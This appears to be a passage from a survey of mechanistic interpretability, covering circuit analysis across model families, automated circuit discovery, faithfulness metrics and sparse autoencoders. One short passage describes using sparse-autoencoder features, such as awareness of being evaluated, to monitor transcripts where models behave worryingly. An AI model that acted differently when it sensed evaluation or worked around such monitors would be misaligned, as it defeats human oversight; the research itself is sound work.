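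Factual recall shows a similar split. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They blocked attention or MLP outputs over five consecutive layers at the last token of the subject, such as a person's name. In the GPT models and most Llama models, blocking the early MLPs damaged recall the most. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention layers also damaged it a great deal. DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen or Llama mostly kept the pattern of the model they started from.

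The overall organisation of circuits seems to carry over between models better than their location. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares a Qwen and a DeepSeek code model and finds dedicated circuits for the same programming concepts in both. Processing peaks around layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model but layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek's. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) groups tasks by how well a circuit found on one task supports another. The groupings agree closely among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but less closely with those for Llama-3.1-8B (0.45 to 0.59).

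### Circuits that tasks share

The same model may also reuse parts of a circuit for another task. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit were also in the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. But the tasks might share these heads only because almost every task requires them.

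Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks ranging from addition to science questions. They ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to every task. If circuits are specific, ablating a task's own circuit should damage it more than ablating another task's. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

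Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points. But few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, so these circuits describe the task as a whole poorly. Addition was an exception at the coarser level. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. *K-MSHC* (2025) also reports that the strongest heads for different tasks in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model overlap very little.

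Even a head that two tasks share may function differently in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt for the same task share, on average, 73% of the heads that output words describing the task, and that these shared heads produce the same outputs. When different tasks share one of these heads, its outputs often differ between tasks.

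Later training can change circuits too. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied an extreme case, in which developers had retrained two seven-billion-parameter models to fill in masked tokens in any order instead of generating text from left to right. For each model before and after retraining, they kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. On the indirect-object task, the overlap they report amounts to about 320 shared connections for the Qwen pair and 160 for the Llama pair. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, it amounts to only about 16 for Qwen and 60 for Llama. The centre of the Countdown circuits also moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5.

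Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserves the old mechanisms on tasks that suit left-to-right processing. That seems to overstate how much is preserved, since most of the top connections changed on those tasks as well. Some of that change may come from the search itself, given how much repeated searches of an unchanged model can differ.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of the attention layers is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. The study compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which each head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Developers use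 it to save memory, because a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text.

In grouped attention, several query heads share each set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four sets per layer, so seven heads share each set. All seven can pass on only what is in their shared value vectors. If those vectors carry something a task needs, removing them deprives all seven heads of it. Venkatesh therefore expects grouped attention to create bottlenecks. But each head can attend to different positions and has its own part of the output matrix, so the seven heads need not do the same thing.

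Venkatesh tested indirect-object identification, induction on random tokens, and recall of simple facts such as capital cities. For each task, he ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until he had caused 80% of the possible damage. He tested facts twice, using those each model knew and then those that all three models in its family knew. The numbers of ablations were:

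| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast is large for induction and facts but small for indirect objects. Within each family, the trend with size depends on the task. Pythia-6.9B needed more ablations than Pythia-1.4B for induction but far fewer for its own facts. Venkatesh also found that when the set of facts changed, the most important heads for factual recall stayed the same in Qwen but not in the two larger Pythia models. He suggests that circuits in models with grouped attention may therefore be easier to monitor.

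### Does grouped attention explain the difference?

Venkatesh's ablations disable more heads at a time in Qwen than in Pythia. Each Qwen ablation removes a set of values shared by a group of six or seven query heads, which disables the whole group. This shows in the indirect-object results, where the five top-ranked heads in each Qwen model all belong to a single group. If the induction experiment worked the same way and each ablation hit a different group, six ablations disabled 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 22 and 28 heads in the larger Pythias. Six sets are about 11% of all the sets of keys and values in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 6% and 3% for the two Pythias. By that measure, the Qwen induction circuits might not be more concentrated than the Pythia ones.

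The result for Pythia-160M is doubtful for another reason. Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit there, because the model did far worse than random guessing on his test. Yet *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a very strong induction head in the same model, with a score of 0.978. Ablating that head harmed copying significantly more than ablating random heads did. The results may differ because Venkatesh's sequences repeat a single token, while the usual test repeats a whole sequence.

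The single bottleneck in the larger Qwen models may not be specific to a task. It lies in layer 0, the first layer, for both identifying indirect objects and recalling facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the top-ranked head is the same for both tasks, and in Qwen2.5-7B the two top heads share one set of values. Finding a name in a sentence and recalling a capital city have little in common, so this part of the model may be necessary for processing any text. That would also explain why the location stays the same across sets of facts. Venkatesh's control ablations of heads in other layers did no damage, but they cannot rule out that layer 0 plays this general role.

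Ablating random heads in layer 0 would be a better control. Xu found that removing any five heads from that layer in Olmo lowered its accuracy at completing sequences such as days of the week by 57.5 percentage points on average. However, ablating the top head made the two smaller Qwen models prefer the wrong name, which is some evidence against general damage, because a model that simply no longer tracked the names might be expected to show no preference. But a damaged model might instead favour whichever name occurs more often.

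Venkatesh also reports a sudden transition in factual recall between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, from a circuit centred on layer 4 to a single bottleneck in layer 0. He writes that the smaller model needs eight ablations, but his table lists one, and he writes elsewhere that all three Qwen models need exactly one. If the correct number is one, the location changes but the number of ablations doesn't. Removing all of layer 0 does lower accuracy much less in Qwen2.5-0.5B (by 36%) than in the other two models (by over 90%). But three model sizes are too few to show that the change is sudden.

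Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenization, and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual prompts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen. Choe and colleagues tested Llama models, which also use grouped attention, and found that most of them rely on early MLPs for factual recall, as the GPT models do. Grouped attention alone therefore cannot explain why early attention matters so much in Qwen. However, the study did not count how many heads recall requires, so Llama circuits could still be more concentrated than Pythia's.

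A controlled experiment would train pairs of models that differ only in how many query heads share each set of keys and values, with the same data, data order, tokenizer and parameter count. It would repeat the training at several sizes and with several random starting points. A version that takes less compute could convert one multi-head model to grouped attention, then give it and an unconverted copy the same amount of extra training.

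The experimenter would then need to ablate single query heads in both kinds of model, leaving shared values intact, and separately ablate groups of equal size. They would also need to compare each ablation with ablating random heads from the same layer, and test its effect on unrelated tasks. If grouped attention concentrates circuits, the grouped models should break after fewer single-head ablations than the others. If they break sooner only when the experimenter removes shared values, the difference comes from the size of the ablation.

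## Searching for circuits automatically, and what the search costs

A controlled experiment of that kind would need circuits from many models, and the Chinchilla study shows that finding even part of one by hand can take months. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of connections. An attention head's output can feed into the query, key or value of any head in a later layer. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers and 66 pairs of earlier and later layers, which gives 3 × 12² × 66 = 28,512 head-to-head connections. Chinchilla has 64 heads in each of 80 layers, which gives 3 × 64² × 3,160 = 38,830,080, or about 1,360 times as many. It also has 600 times the parameters, so each run takes roughly 600 times the computation. Patching every connection separately would therefore take about 800,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small.

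### Pruning one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual circuit study into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it, and a metric. They then represent the model as a graph, typically with heads and MLPs as the nodes and the connections between them as the edges. Finally, they use activation patching to find which edges they can remove. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC).

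ACDC takes the graph, the prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ. It starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn, by replacing what the edge carries with the activation from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

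KL(without the edge) − KL(with the edge) < τ

The edges that remain are the circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small (including those that involve the MLPs, the input and the output), and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests, and each decision depends on the ones before it. The results also depend on the set-up. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric on the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. Changing the corrupted prompts could change the circuit, and in one case so did changing the order in which ACDC tested the edges. Order can matter when edges are redundant. If either of two edges is enough on its own, ACDC removes the first one it tests and then has to keep the other.

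### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of each patch without carrying it out. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If an edge carries e_clean on the clean prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one, the effect of patching it on a metric L is approximately

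change in L ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e, measured on the clean run, is the rate at which L changes with the edge's activation. Multiplying this rate by the change in activation gives a linear estimate of the effect on L.

Three passes through the model are enough to score every edge. A forward pass on each prompt supplies all the clean and corrupted activations. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies the gradient of L with respect to every node's input. That input is the sum of what the incoming edges carry, so a small change to any one edge has the same effect as an equal change to the sum. All the edges into a node therefore share one gradient. If z_u is the output of node u, the score of the edge from u to v is

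score(u → v) = (z_u,corr − z_u,clean) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The rest is cheap arithmetic. The researcher ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps as many as desired.

Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Attribution patching still matched manually found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept improved the match further, so Syed and colleagues recommend using both.

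A straight-line estimate is least reliable where the gradient is close to zero. For example, when a head puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to its query has little effect, although a large change could redirect the head entirely. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) address this with integrated gradients in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several steps, from corrupted to clean, and replace the single gradient in the formula with the average over the steps. With the five steps they recommend, the method takes about five times as much compute as plain attribution patching. It also works with KL divergence, for which the plain method gives every edge a score of zero because the divergence is at its minimum on the unpatched run, where its gradient is zero.

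Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and integrated gradients matched or beat the plain method on all six. On subject-verb agreement, the plain method's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, partly because the method underestimated the effect of the edge from the input to the first MLP. But on the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 80%. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that would account for some of the curvature.

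### Regression instead of patching

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without patching and gradients. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each of many ordinary prompts, records the activations in a matrix X, and fits a linear regression that predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components:

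minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The matrix A holds the weight of each possible connection. The second term penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. The connections with non-zero weights form the circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 cases from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. It got 3.16 edges wrong on average, compared with 2.98 for integrated gradients and 3.61 for plain attribution patching. About four-fifths of its errors were missed edges. It took 16 seconds per case, while integrated gradients took 49 and attribution patching took 34. However, the computation needed for the regression rises with the square of the number of locations studied, so it becomes demanding when there are many components. Yin and colleagues can guarantee that CircuitLasso needs less computation than integrated gradients only when the prompts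 are long enough.

A regression also finds correlations, so it can link two components even if neither influences the other. When Yin and colleagues applied the method to learned features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words such as "himself", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences.

The largest model in the study, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2, appears only in a narrower experiment on predicting people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. CircuitLasso ranked the learned features of one layer by their weight in the prediction, and the researchers removed those related to gender. This took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on patching, and the predictions were slightly more accurate. But the experiment involved no connections between layers, so the evidence that CircuitLasso finds circuits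 comes from much smaller models. Another approach uses gradient descent to learn a gate for each edge and, according to Yin and colleagues, has scaled to the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

### Scoring a circuit

The main test of a circuit is faithfulness. In their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. The score is 1 if the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's, and 0 if it matches the fully ablated model's.

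Faithfulness does not show whether a circuit is complete or whether it contains unnecessary parts. Yao and Prakash (2024) explain in *Circuit Discovery* that a full test of completeness would have to cover every subset of the circuit. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Circuits of different sizes are also hard to compare, because larger ones tend to be more faithful.

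MIB therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it rewards methods that find components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. Lower CMD scores are better:

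| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B, indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | too slow | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
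| Integrated gradients, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The fast methods run on an eight-billion-parameter model and do well there on simple tasks, but they do worse on the science questions, which are closer to what people use large models for. Where exact patching was feasible, it was not always best. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49 on indirect objects, worse than the 0.02 for integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

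A low CMD does not guarantee a small, faithful circuit. Suppose a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior with 2% of the edges or fewer, and all of it with 5% or more. The method would still score about 0.03, because sizes below 5% make up so little of the range. Yet a person might hope to understand a circuit only at those small sizes, and in a model as large as Llama-3.1 8B even 1% of the edges is thousands of connections.

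*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition on the same benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores from several methods and raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. A CPR that far above 1 means the circuits favored the right answer by a much larger margin than the model did, so it is not a sign of fidelity. This team submitted no results for models larger than half a billion parameters. Another team dropped edges that helped on some samples and did harm on others. This brought CMD down to 0.01 or 0.02 on indirect objects in the two smallest models, but on simple multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B the method's CMD was 0.45, far worse than plain attribution patching.

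### How the type of ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues, which originally scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes, at the token positions the circuit specifies, raised the median score well above 100%. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, or when they ablated at every token position, and some combinations gave scores below 0%. Averaging the percentage for each prompt also gave much higher scores than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

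Some of these differences arise because each ablation removes different information. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters. The circuit needs this edge if the ablation sets it to zero, which destroys the positions, but not if the ablation patches in its value from another prompt, which leaves them unchanged. Conmy and colleagues had counted ACDC's omission of such edges as errors, but ACDC perfectly recovered the circuit that patching requires.

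The choice of ablation also affects which circuit a search finds. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 on the indirect-object task when it used activations from corrupted prompts, and 0.29 when it used average activations. But MIB tests every circuit with corrupted prompts, which favours circuits found the same way. A claim that one circuit is the best for a task therefore needs to specify the ablation, the prompts and the metric.

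### When many circuits pass the same tests

Even with all of this fixed, more than one circuit may pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer every time on their own, and an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

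XOR shows how this can happen. It can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when they swapped activations between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 perfect fits.

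Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number, though adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail, whereas prompts can vary far more. Repeated searches in Pythia, described earlier, mostly found the same core connections, and the connections that differed between searches seemed to matter little. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in large models but argue that this would need to be demonstrated.

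Several criteria could narrow the choice. The simplest is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments that still left more than one explanation, and a difference of one node is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique, though completeness is hard to test. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

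Others would reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. How well this reply succeeds depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any circuit whose removal does so. But if the aim is to predict what a model will do with unfamiliar prompts, two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may still give different predictions, and the prompts where they disagree are worth testing next.

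### Agents that search and explain

All the methods so far start a new search for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single agent to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that integrated gradients rank highest. At each step it removes between one and 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges leaving one component, or stops. It receives a reward for shrinking the circuit and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

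After training on 12 variants of three tasks, the agent found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training. For the six behaviours with published circuits, it recovered 42 of the 44 known components. But many of its circuits were large. On a simple logic problem, it kept 1,175 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.83. Brief extra training cut the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92. Khadka acknowledges that searching separately for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits with less computation. The agent also cannot recover an edge that the initial ranking left out.

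MechRL produces a list of edges without explaining what any component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used language model agents to explain the components of known circuits in 84 small transformers. For each component, the agent inspects activations, proposes a role, writes code to test the proposal by ablation or patching, and tries again if the test fails. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) chooses and explains features instead of circuits.

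The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits. Detailed descriptions of individual components were less reliable, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually based their first guesses on the evidence, but failed more often when they had to design and run a test. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are probably out of date.

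These circuits had only about two components each. Khan and colleagues also tested a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the components correctly. But other researchers had published an analysis of that circuit in 2025, so some of Claude's answers may have come from its training data. Khan and colleagues had left the indirect-object task out of their benchmark because of the same risk.

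## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Circuits made of heads, MLPs and neurons are hard to interpret partly because many of these components respond to several unrelated things. If superposition is the reason, the meaningful units are directions in activation space, and researchers don't know in advance which directions those are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find them. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

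### Rewriting one activation

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The SAE's first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a number for every feature i in the dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The vector w_i and the number b_i are learned. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either inactive or active by some positive amount. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each number by that feature's direction d_i and adds up the results, plus a fixed learned vector c:

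x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts all the learned values to minimise a loss, averaged over the saved activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Including the length ‖d_i‖ prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty by making f_i small and d_i long. The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

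As an invented example, take an activation with four entries, x = (3.9, 5.5, 1.8, 0.6), and let c be zero and λ be 0.1. Suppose the encoder makes three features active:

| Feature | Activity | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Travel writing | 2.5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.5, 2, 0) |
| Question | 1 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) |

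The contributions add up to (3.8, 5.5, 2, 0.6). The squared error is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85, so the loss is 0.90. Four features that each matched one entry of x would reproduce it perfectly, but their penalty would be 1.18. The three features therefore give a lower loss, despite their small error.

When a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, many different combinations can reproduce the same activation, and only the preference for few active features narrows the choice. Stronger algorithms exist for this problem, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose a simple encoder in *Towards Monosemanticity*, partly because a stronger one might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

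The penalty also shrinks the activity of features that should be active. Two later designs avoid this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. With k = 2, the example above would lose its "question" feature. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, and its loss counts the active features instead of adding up their activity.

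### From one layer to whole model families

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of a one-layer transformer with only 512 neurons. It was unclear then whether the method would work on a large model. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

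Many of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including misspelt variable names, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Both results fit the interpretation that the feature represents errors in code. Patching a whole attention head usually reveals less about what the head represents.

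Some features fired on a particular position in a list, whether the items were numbers, letters or first names. They resemble the "Nth item in a list" variable that Lieberum and colleagues looked for in Chinchilla, but no one had to guess them in advance.

Since 2024, the published suites have covered more layers and models, with smaller dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Most dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, but they reach a million at four layers of each model. The suite also includes transcoders, which reproduce what an MLP computes and are more useful than SAEs for tracing circuits. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of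 seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters, using dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features.

Anthropic also uses SAEs on its frontier models. According to the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, researchers there typically start from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important features active in them, such as features for distress or awareness of being evaluated. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts.

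### How much a larger dictionary helps

Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error for GPT-4 depends on the number of features n and the number active at once, k. They divide the error by that of a baseline which always predicts the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the baseline. The best fit was

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

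For 32 active features, this simplifies to

error ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The formula gives an error of 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million. Halving the first part takes about 70 times as many features. The second part is a floor that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues had not expected this floor, and suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. Allowing more features to be active lowers the floor, but only to about 0.18 at k = 128, and makes the descriptions longer.

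Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Templeton and colleagues found that their training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, which is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) includes the diversity of the training activations in such laws because repeating data brings diminishing returns.

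A small reconstruction error can still remove information that the model needs. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE. The model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The more common measure compares the damage with that of setting the residual stream to zero, by which the same SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. The 10% figure is more informative, because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. An explanation built only from these features therefore leaves out much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a far weaker model.

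### Split features, missing concepts and unexplained error

As Templeton and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, some features split into finer ones. The smallest dictionary had one "San Francisco" feature, the next had two related features, and the largest had eleven. It is unclear which of these dictionaries, if any, matches the units that Claude uses. Researchers choose the width of a dictionary, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and it need not match the unknown number of features in the model.

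A general feature can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept. A feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" is active instead. Because of this effect, called absorption, an inactive feature is weak evidence that its concept is absent. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team trained the suite with a version of Matryoshka loss, which requires good reconstructions at several dictionary widths and helps reduce absorption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out a more basic problem, which is that reconstruction cannot show that features are separate if they always occur together.

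Other concepts never get a feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features to have that chance. The information may still be present in other forms. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. But someone looking for a single feature that represents a rare and dangerous concept could easily miss the concept.

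Another obstacle in 2024 was dead features, which never fire. They made up about 2% of the smallest Claude dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which had about 12 million features left in use. This turned out to be mostly an engineering problem. Gao and colleagues cut the share to 7% by changing the initial weights and adding a training term that makes dead features model the remaining error. The Qwen Team used the same kind of term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all its SAEs.

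The unexplained error is harder to remove, and the usual measure, the share of variance explained, can hide it. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some later SAEs seem to do far better, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that such scores can mislead. A few very large entries in a model's activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reproduces this direction scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

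### Whether two runs find the same features

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features, 42% were shared, and after nine training runs about 35% of features still appeared in only one run.

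The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings, so a single run misses some interpretable features. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which weakens the hope that scaling up will converge on a definitive list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete inventory of the model's features.

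The training rule also affects how consistent SAEs are between runs. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs trained with the original activity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) finds the same trade-off in Pythia-160M. With about 32 active features, the original design scored 0.90 for consistency between runs and explained 84% of the variance, while TopK scored 0.84 and explained 90%.

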